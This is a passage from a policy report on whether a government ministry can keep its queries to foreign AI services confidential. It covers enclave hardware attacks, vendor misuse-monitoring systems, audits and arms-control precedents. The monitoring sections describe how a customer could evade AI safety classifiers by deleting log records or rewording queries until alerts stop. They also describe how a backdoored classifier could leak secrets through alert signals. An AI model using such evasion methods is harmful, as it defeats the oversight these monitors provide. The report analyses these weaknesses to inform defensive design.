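Security researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 that whoever runs the machine can get around these protections, often cheaply. The table draws on four attacks described by KU Leuven, Keysight (*DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing*, 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026), and Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026). SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

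| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical access and a device costing under €50 | They extracted protected data from Intel SGX and AMD SEV servers |
| WireTap | Physical access and up to about $1,000 of equipment | They defeated Intel SGX on servers with older memory |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | They broke Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with current memory, and passed Nvidia's attestation with no protection running |
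| TDXRay | Control of the host's software, with no physical access | They reconstructed users' prompts from Intel TDX |

The three physical attacks place a device between the processor and its memory. The data passing through it is encrypted, but on the systems TEE.fail targets, the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets. Earlier estimates put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts.

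TEE.fail matters most here because it extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. With a stolen key, the researchers could sign a report for any machine, protected or not. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forged report with nonsense contents passed at Intel's highest trust level. The researchers also presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. A hostile host could take a key from one genuine server, route the ministry's traffic to an unprotected machine, and answer the attestation check with a forged report. The ministry's computer would verify the signature and send its queries.

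The manufacturers don't dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms that its technology isn't meant to stop physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same position and planned no firmware update. Intel has also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware. The manufacturers assume that the data centre's operator guards the building. That is reasonable for a bank that trusts its cloud company and wants protection from hackers, but a foreign ministry is trying to avoid relying on the operator.

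A hobbyist with a soldering iron can't easily get into a Google data centre, but a government could order the operator to admit government technicians, or could recruit one of the employees who replace faulty memory.

The ministry can limit the damage from a stolen key by accepting attestation reports only from specific processors that it knows are in a secure building. A key stolen from any other server is then useless. Apple's hardware ledger and its second manufacturer serve a similar purpose. These measures work well against outsiders but less well against a host that cooperates with the attacker, because the approved processors are in the host's own building.

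TDXRay needs no access to the building. Before a model processes a prompt, software converts each piece of text into numbers by looking it up in a table. A host that watches which parts of memory the CPU uses during these lookups can work out the text without decrypting anything. *OTRO* (2026) reports that the reconstructed prompts were more than 90% accurate across several model families. Confidential GPUs don't prevent this, because the lookup happens on the CPU before the GPU receives anything.

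Hornetz and colleagues found that all three generations of Intel server processor they tested were vulnerable, but they did not test AMD's. Intel's guarantees also exclude this type of leak. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) notes that the chip makers advertise protection even when an attacker has taken over the server's operating system. An attacker with that control can use TDXRay to obtain the text.

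Unlike the physical attacks, TDXRay can be fixed in software, by making the lookup follow the same pattern whatever the text is. The researchers built such a lookup for the full vocabulary of Llama 3.2, with a slowdown they considered acceptable. They warned Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. A ministry considering a sealed service on Intel processors should ask whether its supplier has installed this fix, and check for it in the published code.

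Physical attacks also worry suppliers, because a ministry that keeps the machine on its own premises could attach the device and put the supplier's weights at risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite advice from the research organisation RAND that enclaves for models with dangerous capabilities should include protection against physical attack, which the chips described above don't offer.

### Chip makers and compelled updates

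Even if the building were perfectly guarded, the ministry would still depend on the companies that design the chips. Anderson and colleagues point out that hardware designers "always retain, whether they want it or not, the power to extract the data". InfoQ (2025) reported a reader's simpler concern that a manufacturer could be compelled to share the keys it holds. A manufacturer that wanted to help an intelligence agency could also certify a fake chip as genuine.

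Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Apple and Google are all American. Requiring signatures from two manufacturers protects against one that is careless or corrupt, but the US government can approach both.

American law gives the government less obvious power over a chip maker than over a cloud company. Section 702 applies to providers of communication services, and a company that has sold a processor has no access to the messages passing through it. The government could try the All Writs Act, as it did against Apple in 2016, or ask for voluntary help. There is no known public case of a manufacturer certifying a fake chip for an agency, and a manufacturer caught doing so would lose a great deal of business abroad. For a ministry, the software is probably a bigger risk than the chip maker.

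In an ordinary cloud, local staff are unlikely to catch a compelled update, and Computer Weekly adds that an American parent company probably holds the keys that mark an update as official. Attestation helps the ministry considerably, because altered software has a different fingerprint and the ministry's computer will reject it until somebody adds it to the approved list.

Much then depends on who keeps the list of approved software. Apple's devices accept only software Apple has approved, and Apple promises to publish all of it. If a court ordered Apple to produce a version that copies one user's requests, Apple would have to publish that version or users' devices would reject it. A ministry could go further and keep its own list, adding a build only after its experts have examined it.

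Reviewing each update has two drawbacks. Some updates repair security holes, so a ministry that takes six weeks to review each one will spend those weeks either exposed or without service. The review could also miss a well-disguised back door, such as a slight mathematical weakness in an encryption library that looks like an honest mistake. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems of sealed AI services.

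The ministry must also control the program on its own computers that checks the reports. If the supplier writes and updates that program, the supplier could be compelled to issue an update that switches off the check.

### What escapes the enclave

Encrypting a query does not hide who sent it, when it was sent or how large it is. Google hides the sender in two ways. A relay run by another company conceals users' internet addresses, and anonymous tokens let a phone prove that it may use the service without revealing whose phone it is. Anderson and colleagues found that an attacker who studied the timing of traffic might still identify users under certain conditions. Google replied that the system has so many users that it is hard to match a request to a person.

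A ministry on a dedicated server has no other users' traffic to hide its queries among. It could send dummy queries to disguise its working pattern, but that is expensive. If it sends its million queries during an eight-hour day, it averages about 35 a second. To keep up that rate around the clock, it would have to pay for three million queries a day, two million of them fake. It would also have to make all messages the same length.

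Tools leak queries more directly. Suppose an official asks a sealed model whether the director of a named shipping company has ties to a foreign minister, and the model searches the web. The enclave has to send both names to a search engine, which has to read them to run the search. The search company, possibly another American one, now knows who interests the ministry, and the websites the model opens may record the visit. An agent that books travel or runs code on an outside service reveals even more.

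The ministry can prevent this by switching off outside tools or by letting the model search only the ministry's own documents over an encrypted connection. Google's system blocks outgoing data by default, which is the right starting point. But a model without web access is less useful for research, which may be what officials most want it for.

### Computing on encrypted data

Two mathematical techniques could in principle hide queries without requiring the ministry to trust the chips. With homomorphic encryption, a server calculates on numbers that stay encrypted. If the ministry encrypts 2 and 3, the server can produce an encrypted 5 without revealing any of the three numbers to the host, and only the ministry can decrypt the result. A language model's arithmetic consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so the method can in theory run one.

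Multi-party computation divides the work among several companies, each of which sees only fragments of the query that are meaningless on their own. To hide the number 7, the ministry might send 52 to one company and −45 to another. Each company can add its own fragments privately, but multiplying hidden numbers generally requires the companies to exchange messages, and a language model multiplies billions of numbers for each token. The ministry also has to trust the companies not to pool their fragments, which the US government could order them to do if they are all American.

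Both techniques are far too slow for frontier models. Anderson and colleagues judged homomorphic encryption to be "many orders of magnitude" away from adequate speed and multi-party computation to be infeasible in practice, although both can already handle small tasks such as producing a digital signature. PUMA, a multi-party system that researchers at Ant Group published in 2023, took about five minutes to produce a single token with LLaMA-7B. At that speed, a 300-token answer takes 25 hours. The protected H100 that Wang and colleagues tested would produce an answer of that length in about 12 seconds with Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, making it roughly 7,500 times faster. The comparison is rough because the hardware differs and PUMA is no longer new, but even if PUMA were a hundred times faster, the answer would still take 15 minutes.

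### What a ministry can reasonably trust

A ministry can reasonably trust a sealed service to keep its queries from curious employees and from most hackers who break into the host. A warrant for stored data should also produce very little, since the company holds no plaintext and no key. To get the queries, an agency would need the host's active help or someone working for it inside the data centre, and would have to arrange this before the ministry sent them. If the host kept plaintext logs, the agency could copy a month of queries afterwards with only a court order. A sealed service therefore gives the ministry real protection against routine demands and bulk collection.

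A ministry can't count on that protection against an intelligence agency that badly wants its queries in particular and has power over the host. Chuang and colleagues advise that "Users of TEEs [enclaves] must ensure they trust their cloud". That advice is hard to follow for a customer that turned to confidential computing because it didn't trust the cloud.

How much protection a ministry is buying depends on details that brochures often leave out, such as whether its own experts can rebuild the software, whether it controls the list of approved builds, and whether the host can substitute other machines. If the answers are good, an interior ministry could sensibly send personal files, draft regulations and most police paperwork to a foreign-hosted model protected by confidential computing. A trade ministry preparing for talks with Washington should keep its negotiating position off any server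 run by an American company, even one with that protection.

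## Can misuse be detected without the supplier reading the queries?

Software can search a customer's queries for forbidden uses and report what it finds without any employee of the supplier reading them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced systems that do this, after business customers objected to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. The systems suit a bank that worries about stolen passwords, but they suit a foreign ministry less well. Most alerts about the ministry's work would be false, and under both systems someone who works for the ministry would have to read the text to find out which alerts were real.

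### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026 and had opened a public beta by 25 November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Under EFS, the model answers a query as usual, and a copy of the query goes into a storage account that the customer rents from Amazon or Google and locks with its own encryption keys. After that, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps its own copy. Automated software then analyses a rolling window of the most recent traffic in this log.

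When the software finds a worrying pattern, it produces an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the alert, looks up the queries in its own log and decides what to do. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that Anthropic consulted, described this as keeping custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

The window lets the software connect requests that look harmless individually. In September, Anthropic reported an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

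Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, and a ministry that wants no Anthropic employee to read its queries has to turn on fully automated review. On Amazon Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company, not Anthropic, runs the monitoring. Some features fall outside the arrangement, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* warns customers not to rely on the system to block them. If an official uploads a cabinet paper through the separate file-storage feature, for example, Anthropic keeps it until somebody deletes it or it expires.

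### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, PSP targets the same kind of scattered misuse, such as a cyberattack split over several queries. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was then still testing it with early customers.

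The main difference from Anthropic's system is that the supplier, OpenAI, also gets an alert. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only a safety signal with a category and a severity. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal, and can choose to share the text to support its case.

By late November, OpenAI was documenting three arrangements:

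- With zero data retention plus PSP, the customer stores the content and OpenAI's automated systems analyse it.
- With "Private Retention", OpenAI stores the content in encrypted logs, and no person reads it "unless required by applicable law".
- With "Safety Retention", OpenAI may keep queries that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read them.

OpenAI has the final say over which of these applies. It can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, and it can impose Safety Retention if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its promise not to read a ministry's queries therefore lasts until it decides that the risk is severe. It has to give written notice first, so the ministry would at least have a chance to stop sending anything sensitive.

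The technical white paper that OpenAI promised for September now exists, and the documentation refers customers to the paper's first appendix for details of Private Retention.

Neither company's announcement makes clear whether a foreign ministry qualifies. Anthropic lists the public sector among the groups that helped design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), but customers must apply, and submitting the form doesn't guarantee access. OpenAI also requires prior approval.

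### Custody, alerts and court orders

| | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's PSP, customer storage | OpenAI's PSP, OpenAI storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the log | The customer, in an account with a cloud company | The customer | OpenAI, in encrypted form |
| Who runs the analysis | Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who gets the alert | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The same |
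| Who can suspend service | Anthropic or the cloud company, under their general terms | OpenAI, using the signal | OpenAI, using the signal |
| What an American court could get from the companies | The log, readable if the cloud company can use the key; any stored classifier results | Signals and account records, and the log if an American cloud company stores it | Signals, account records and the log, readable if OpenAI can decrypt it |

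A ministry that fears American courts may be worse off with EFS than with strict zero retention, which keeps no log. EFS creates a log and stores it in an account with Amazon or Google, both American companies. The monitoring software must decrypt the log to analyse it, so the ministry can't keep the key offline. If the cloud company's own key service holds the key, a warrant may well produce plaintext. OpenAI describes its storage as "infrastructure the customer controls", which could include a server on the ministry's premises, but the software must still process the decrypted text somewhere.

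A system can't detect patterns of behaviour over time unless it retains some information, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

OpenAI's Private Retention looks weaker still. In August, OpenAI said that its staff would have no copy of the keys to content stored this way. But the exception for legally required human review would make little sense if OpenAI couldn't decrypt the text. Its automated systems have to decrypt it, and a court could order the company to do so the same way. The order might not produce everything, since the documentation for some services mentions keeping flagged content and a sample of requests.

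The companies also keep some records about customers whose text they don't store. Under its older zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *API and data retention* allowed the company to keep flagged queries for up to two years, even under zero retention. The December version still lists flagged content and legal holds as exceptions to the older agreements. A ministry joining EFS should get written confirmation that no such exception applies to it.

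### When the customer is the suspect

Companies designed these systems with Anthropic and OpenAI to protect themselves from insiders, thieves and misbehaving AI agents. In each case, the security team that receives the alert wants to stop the misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue, and a bank has good reason to staff it well.

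The same is true of some misuse inside a ministry. If a police officer uses the model to track a former partner, or a foreign spy logs in with an official's password, the ministry wants to know. EFS would then serve the ministry and Anthropic equally well.

But if the minister ordered the file on opposition journalists, the alert goes to the minister's own staff, who can close the case without telling anyone. They also learn which queries the software flagged, so Anthropic's system would in effect help the ministry evade Anthropic's rules by rewording queries until the alerts stop.

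PSP makes an alert harder to hide because OpenAI receives the signal too. OpenAI could ask the ministry what happened, and the ministry could reply that the police were conducting a lawful investigation. Without seeing the text, OpenAI would have to accept that answer or cut off the ministry based only on the alert's category and severity.

EFS might not raise an alert for political surveillance. Like Fable 5's classifiers, it is aimed at cyber and biological misuse, along with stolen credentials, and Anthropic's examples of what it detects don't include political surveillance. A supplier that wanted to use such software to enforce its surveillance rules would first have to build a classifier to detect violations.

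A ministry that controls the log could also delete the 20 forbidden queries before the software analyses them. The supplier could prevent this by having its server number and sign each record, and by refusing further service when a number is missing. Anthropic's interface rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations whose retention settings don't comply, but this is a much weaker check because it covers only the settings, not the records.

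### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose the supplier builds a surveillance classifier, and the ministry sends one million queries a day, 20 of them forbidden. If the classifier catches 95% of the forbidden queries, it would find 19 of the 20. The number of false alerts depends on how often it wrongly flags the other 999,980.

| Share of legitimate queries wrongly flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Chance that a given alert is true |
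|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 | About 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 19 | About 100 | 16% |
| 0.001% | 19 | About 10 | 66% |

Even if a classifier wrongly flagged only one legitimate query in a thousand, more than 98% of its alerts would be false, because forbidden queries are so rare in this setting.

The supplier can't detect misuse just by counting alerts without reading the text. At the 0.1% rate, an innocent ministry would set off about 1,000 alerts a day, give or take about 30 by chance, so an extra 19 true alerts would be too few to stand out. Over 30 days, the 570 true alerts would exceed the usual chance variation. But the supplier would need to know the ministry's normal error rate almost exactly, because an innocent ministry with a rate of 0.102% instead of 0.1% would produce about the same total, and one big fraud trial could change the rate by more than that.

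Assessing people instead of single queries would help a good deal. Suppose the million queries come from 5,000 officials who send 200 each. If the software assessed each official's recent queries together and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would produce five false cases instead of 1,000 false alerts. This is a strong technical argument for rolling windows, but that accuracy would be difficult to reach. With the single-query classifier, each official would have about an 18% chance of at least one false alert every day, so the software would have to analyse how queries fit together and not just count suspicious ones. It would also need a record of which official sent each query, and the ministry could defeat it by spreading the work over 20 people.

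Even a far better classifier couldn't classify every query correctly, because the purpose may be missing from the text. An official who asks for a journalist's travel dates might be arranging bodyguards after a death threat, but only a person who questions the official or opens the case file can find out whether that is the reason.

### Who could read the flagged text

Checking the alerts is manageable, but finding a reviewer whom both sides accept is harder. Seven full-time reviewers could handle the 1,019 alerts if each took three minutes to check, and one reviewer would be enough at the 0.01% rate.

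The supplier's own staff would be the most sceptical readers of the alerts, and the classifier would greatly reduce how much they had to read. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the day's forbidden queries, they would have to read about 150 randomly chosen alerts, compared with 139,000 randomly chosen queries without the classifier. But about 147 of those 150 alerts would contain legitimate government work, and a ministry that bought the system to keep foreigners out of its files is unlikely to let the supplier's staff read them.

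OpenAI's appeal process lets the customer decide whether to disclose its queries, which is better for confidentiality but awkward in practice. An innocent ministry can clear itself most convincingly by handing over the text. It might do so for one alert, but not for 1,000 a day. If OpenAI suspended service whenever the ministry refused, the ministry would have to disclose its queries or lose access.

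The reviewer could instead be an official of the recipient state who doesn't answer to the minister. A judge, a data protection authority or an inspector of the intelligence services could read the flagged text under local secrecy law and tell the supplier only whether a use broke the rules. This would probably work well in a country with independent courts, but it would add little to the ministry's own assurances where the government controls the courts. Those are also the countries where a supplier has most reason to worry about files on journalists.

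Relying on classifiers alone to detect misuse would be rash. American law requires OpenAI to report apparent images of child sexual abuse, and the company keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers with zero retention. The purpose of a query matters much less in judging these images than in judging whether a foreign government is conducting political surveillance, so accusing a government of that calls for at least as much care.

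### Summaries instead of alerts

A supplier can also show its staff what customers do in general without showing them any single query. Anthropic described a research system that does this, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries into clusters, and analysts see only clusters with enough different users. Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In real traffic, it helped find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines.

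Clio would be less useful for detecting misuse by the ministry. The minimum cluster size that protects individual users would also hide 20 queries sent by one official. Anthropic could lower the minimum for the ministry's account, but then it would get a fairly detailed description of the ministry's work. An intelligence agency would value a weekly list of an interior ministry's main topics even if it quoted no queries. Clio also doesn't protect the queries from Anthropic as a whole, because it runs on plaintext that Anthropic holds.

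### Sealing the classifier in with the model

In EFS and PSP, the customer has to trust the company that runs the monitoring software. Neither company's announcement describes a way for outsiders to check what that software does with the text. Gogia thinks such systems are clearly feasible and that verification is the hard part.

Protected hardware could let the ministry check the monitoring. The classifier would score each query inside the same enclave as the model, and the ministry could verify the classifier by remote attestation. To detect patterns across queries, the classifier would save an encrypted record that only an approved enclave could open later. The ministry would receive the answer, and the supplier would receive a safety signal in a fixed format. No one at the supplier or the cloud company would see plaintext unless the hardware's protections failed.

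OpenAI is interested in this approach. Tetali argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and with better guarantees than a written policy. In the same talk, Tetali lists appeals and incidents among the challenges. Both are difficult because people investigating a disputed alert or a serious incident need to read the text that the system was built to hide.

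The supplier and the ministry would want to inspect different parts of a sealed classifier. The supplier needs to know that every query passes through it and that the ministry can't switch it off. Attestation can show both, and the supplier can withhold the key to the model's weights if the classifier is missing.

The ministry wants to know what the classifier looks for, but the supplier has good reason not to reveal it, because a customer with its own copy of the classifier could test queries privately until one passed. Apple had a similar problem in 2021, when it planned to check photos on iPhones against a list of known child abuse images. Within two weeks of the announcement, outsiders had extracted the matching software from the phones and made two unrelated images that it treated as the same.

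The ministry would learn little from the classifier's weights, because nobody can read a list of forbidden topics out of billions of numbers. It would learn more by running a few thousand of its own documents through the sealed classifier and seeing which ones set off alerts. A limit on the number of tests would keep the ministry from finding every gap in the classifier's coverage. The ministry should also inspect the small program that writes the signals. That program is ordinary code, so the ministry's experts can confirm that it sends only a category and a severity.

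### What alerts reveal over time

Suppose each signal gives one of eight categories and one of four severities. There are then 32 possible messages, so each signal carries at most five bits. At 1,019 alerts a day, that is about 640 bytes, roughly as much as 100 words of English. A classifier working as intended would reveal much less than that about the text, but a rigged one could use the full capacity to leak a password or an informant's name, a few letters at a time.

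Even honest signals can reveal a lot, because the supplier knows which account sent them and when. A sudden series of alerts about a pathogen from a health ministry may mean that it is dealing with an outbreak it hasn't announced. If the supplier kept every signal for seven years, the limit Anthropic sets for classifier scores in its Slack app, it would have about 2.6 million from the interior ministry.

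The enclave can hide individual queries by sending the supplier weekly totals of alerts with a random number added to each, a technique called differential privacy. If the random number is typically around 14 in either direction, nobody can tell from one week's total whether the ministry sent a particular query. This protection weakens if the work continues. Ten real alerts a week about nerve agents would be hard to see in any single total, but averaging a year of totals reduces the noise to about two, which makes the ten alerts detectable.

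Delay and noise also make the signals less useful to the supplier. A weekly total arrives too late to stop an attack in progress, and it doesn't show the ministry's security team which account a thief is using. A sensible design would therefore send detailed alerts to the ministry immediately and delayed, noisy totals to the supplier. That would help the ministry respond to stolen passwords, but again only the ministry could investigate its own conduct.

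### Secret changes to the categories

A sealed classifier is the only program that both reads every query and reports to the outside, so a spy agency that can't get the plaintext would want to control it. The agency could then extract information without changing the format of the signals. Suppose a trade ministry is preparing for talks with Washington, and a new version of the classifier also flags any document that states the lowest offer the ministry would accept. It labels these documents "cyber, low severity". The ministry sees a few more false alarms, and the agency learns which official has the document and when the position changed.

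Critics of Apple's photo-scanning plan had the same fear, that governments would demand that Apple add other images to the list, such as political cartoons. Apple replied that it would use only entries supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions, and that nobody could read anything until an account had about 30 matches. It abandoned the plan in December 2022. Its safeguards would be harder to apply to a language classifier, because two organisations can't compare neural networks entry by entry, as they can lists of images.

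The ministry could insist on testing each new version of the classifier before accepting it. It might keep 1,000 sensitive but permitted documents, including trade papers, and run them through the old and new versions inside the enclave. If the old version flagged two trade papers and the new one flagged 40, the ministry would have good grounds to ask why. The supplier would dislike the delay, since it wants to respond to a new jailbreak within hours.

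Testing can't rule out deliberate sabotage. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it that no feasible amount of outside testing will find. The classifier behaves normally on every document the ministry tries and misbehaves only on inputs that contain a secret pattern. To exploit the backdoor, an agency would have to get that pattern into the ministry's documents, for instance in a draft treaty sent by its country's diplomats.

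The ministry is therefore safer limiting what can leave the enclave than relying on understanding the classifier. If the signal-writing program could send the supplier at most ten alerts a day, a rigged classifier could leak only 50 bits a day, plus whatever the timing revealed. That is enough to mark ten queries as interesting, but far too little to copy one. But the limit would also make the alerts much less useful to the supplier. At the 0.1% error rate, ten randomly chosen alerts would include one of the 19 true ones on only about one day in six.

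## Could an independent auditor check use instead?

An auditor that both sides trust could read a small share of the ministry's queries and tell the supplier only whether the ministry had followed the rules. Governments already accept similar outside checks on bank data, chemical plants and nuclear sites, though the auditor of an AI service would have far more material to check. No such auditor exists yet, and one that did the job well would become a target for spies because of the secrets it learned.

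### What the auditor would do

Suppose the ministry and its supplier jointly hire an auditor and give it access to the ministry's query log. The auditor's staff read the queries that a safety classifier has flagged, plus a random sample of the others. Where the text doesn't reveal a query's purpose, they can question the official or open the case file, which the supplier's own reviewers could hardly do from abroad. Once a month, the auditor tells the supplier whether the ministry followed the rules. Twelve yes-or-no answers a year contain only 12 bits, far less than a sealed classifier's alerts could carry in a day.

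In a lighter version, the auditor checks the monitoring system instead of the queries. The auditor confirms that every query passes through the classifier, that nobody deletes records, and that the ministry's security team investigates alerts instead of just closing them. This exposes much less of the ministry's work, but the auditor can't uncover a file on journalists that the classifier has missed.

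Either way, the supplier has to act on the auditor's finding without being able to check it, so the contract should settle in advance what happens if the auditor reports a violation and who hears an appeal. It also has to define forbidden uses more precisely than today's usage policies do, because the auditor will have to decide whether a police file involves surveillance or a lawful investigation.

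The supplier's promise not to read queries needs a separate audit. Without seeing any queries, an auditor can examine the supplier's records of who opened stored text, the software on its servers, its encryption keys and its deletion schedule. This audit would probably catch carelessness and broken procedures, but it couldn't prove that no hidden copy exists. Access records omit any access that the system didn't log, and a company under a secret court order may have to hide the order from the auditor too.

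| | Audit of the ministry's use | Audit of the supplier's promise |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor inspects | Queries, case files and officials' explanations | Access records, software, keys and deletion |
| Who gets the verdict | The supplier | The ministry |
| Whose secrets the auditor learns | The ministry's | The supplier's |
| How the other side could cheat | Delete records, or do the forbidden work with another supplier | Keep an unrecorded copy |

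### The SWIFT overseers

The US Treasury began searching international payment messages to trace terrorists' money soon after the attacks of September 2001. The messages came from SWIFT, a company based in Belgium that carries them between banks. Until the end of 2009, SWIFT kept a full copy of the relevant messages in the United States. It then split its system into an American and a European zone, so the Treasury needed an agreement with the EU to keep getting the European data.

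That 2010 agreement reverses the roles in the ministry's case, because the foreign government does the reading and the overseers restrain it. But the overseers do much the same job as an AI auditor would, examining one side's secret work and vouching for it to the other.

The agreement's text, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement between the European Union* (2010), requires the Treasury to send a copy of any order for SWIFT data to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol verifies that the order explains why the data is necessary and is as narrow as possible. Once Europol agrees, the order binds SWIFT in both Europe and America, and SWIFT counts as having obeyed European law. SWIFT therefore avoids the usual choice between breaking European law and breaking American law.

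The second check applies when Treasury analysts search the data. They must record a reason to believe that each search concerns someone linked to terrorism. Independent overseers can watch the searches live, demand more justification and block any search that appears to break the rules. SWIFT appoints most of the overseers, and the European Commission appoints one, who needs American agreement and an American security clearance.

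The overseers' reported record is good. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), analysts ran 29,807 searches between December 2018 and November 2021. The overseers checked every one within a working day, queried 697 and blocked 114 as too broad. The Treasury passed on no results until they had finished. An auditor of AI use would rarely be able to intervene before any harm occurred, because a model answers in seconds.

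The overseers also had far less to review than the ministry would produce. Four of them shared about 40 searches per working day, or ten each. At that pace, reviewing the ministry's 1,019 daily alerts would take about 100 people instead of seven.

A joint EU and American team reviews the whole arrangement every few years. In 2022 the European members signed non-disclosure agreements, examined 20 randomly chosen searches and found no violations, although they could not see some details of those searches. A clean sample of 20 is weak evidence, much less convincing than the overseers' complete check, because it would occur one time in twenty even if 14% of all searches, more than 4,000, had broken the rules.

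Europol's check has attracted more criticism. Statewatch's *Transfer of personal financial data by Europol to the United States* reproduces a statement in which Europol's supervisors noted that it doesn't see the payment data or know how much SWIFT hands over. EDRi's *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review* describes an early inspection that found the American requests too abstract to check, with a lot of information supplied orally. The EU's data protection supervisor later inspected Europol again and concluded that Europol handled the checks well overall but relied on an American analysis it had never seen (EDPS, 2019). Nobody compared the request that Europol approved with the one that SWIFT received. An AI auditor could similarly approve one version of a classifier while the supplier runs another, although remote attestation would help prevent that.

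Europol also receives almost half of the leads from the searches it helps make possible, which gives it a reason to approve requests. The Commission has stressed that Europol must keep its work with American investigators separate from its checks on them.

The United States could also limit who checked the auditors' work. In 2014 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, asked to see an audit of Europol's part in the programme. An EU body had written the audit, but a side agreement let the United States veto the sharing of any information it had supplied. The Ombudsman was legally bound to keep the document secret, but the United States still used its veto, and she had to close the case. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had approved the side agreement. If a supplier state negotiated similar terms for AI audits,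 the recipient's parliament might never find out how well the audits worked.

The most serious allegation was that American spies had bypassed the overseers. The European Parliament's *Resolution on the suspension of the TFTP agreement* (2013) responded to leaked documents about direct NSA access to payment messages. It passed by 280 votes to 254 and asked the Commission to suspend the agreement. The Commission had already responded negatively, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for suspension of SWIFT-TFTP* (2013), and the agreement survived. If the allegation was true, even perfect oversight could have missed the NSA's access, because the overseers watched only the Treasury's system.

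The United States hasn't made a similar commitment for AI. The preamble of the 2010 agreement states that the agreement sets no precedent for any other form of data.

### Inspections that leave secrets covered

Weapons inspectors often have to answer a question about a site without seeing everything in it, under an arrangement called managed access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors don't learn a company's whole recipe. It can also ask inspectors to enter a random selection of buildings instead of all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means.

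The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has a similar rule in its Additional Protocol. A state can protect commercial secrets and information that would help others build a bomb, but only if inspectors can still give credible assurance that the state has no undeclared nuclear material.

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a machine that would reveal even less, but it never went into routine use. It would measure a sealed container and show a green light if the container held more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. Nobody would see the measurements, because they could reveal a warhead's design. The host country needed to be sure that the machine leaked nothing, and the inspectors that the host hadn't rigged it.

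An AI auditor could copy some of these methods by reading queries inside the ministry's own building, with informants' names blacked out, and choosing departments at random. But the chemical and nuclear tests work because nerve agents and plutonium have known physical signatures. Spying on journalists has no such signature, so somebody eventually has to read the text and judge it.

Nuclear inspectors also use seals, which show whether a state has opened a container but don't stop it from doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recommends that AI hardware likewise show evidence of tampering, because making it completely tamper-proof against a state is unrealistic. Numbering the records in the query log would similarly show the auditor if any had been deleted.

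These precedents are less reassuring when a state has something to hide. In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, so the rules most relevant to such a state remained untested. States can also interfere with the choice of inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew permission for several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors to work there.

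### Checks on exported weapons

The United States attaches conditions to its weapons exports and checks some of the weapons after delivery. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers commercial sales, and the Pentagon's Golden Sentry covers sales and transfers between governments. For sensitive items such as Stinger missiles, officials visit the buyer's depots and compare serial numbers with a list.

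Inspectors sometimes fail to complete even the count. The Pentagon's inspector general reported that, as of June 2023, inventories were overdue for about $1.0 billion of the $1.7 billion worth of such items sent to Ukraine. The war explains much of the delay, since inspectors could not easily visit units at the front.

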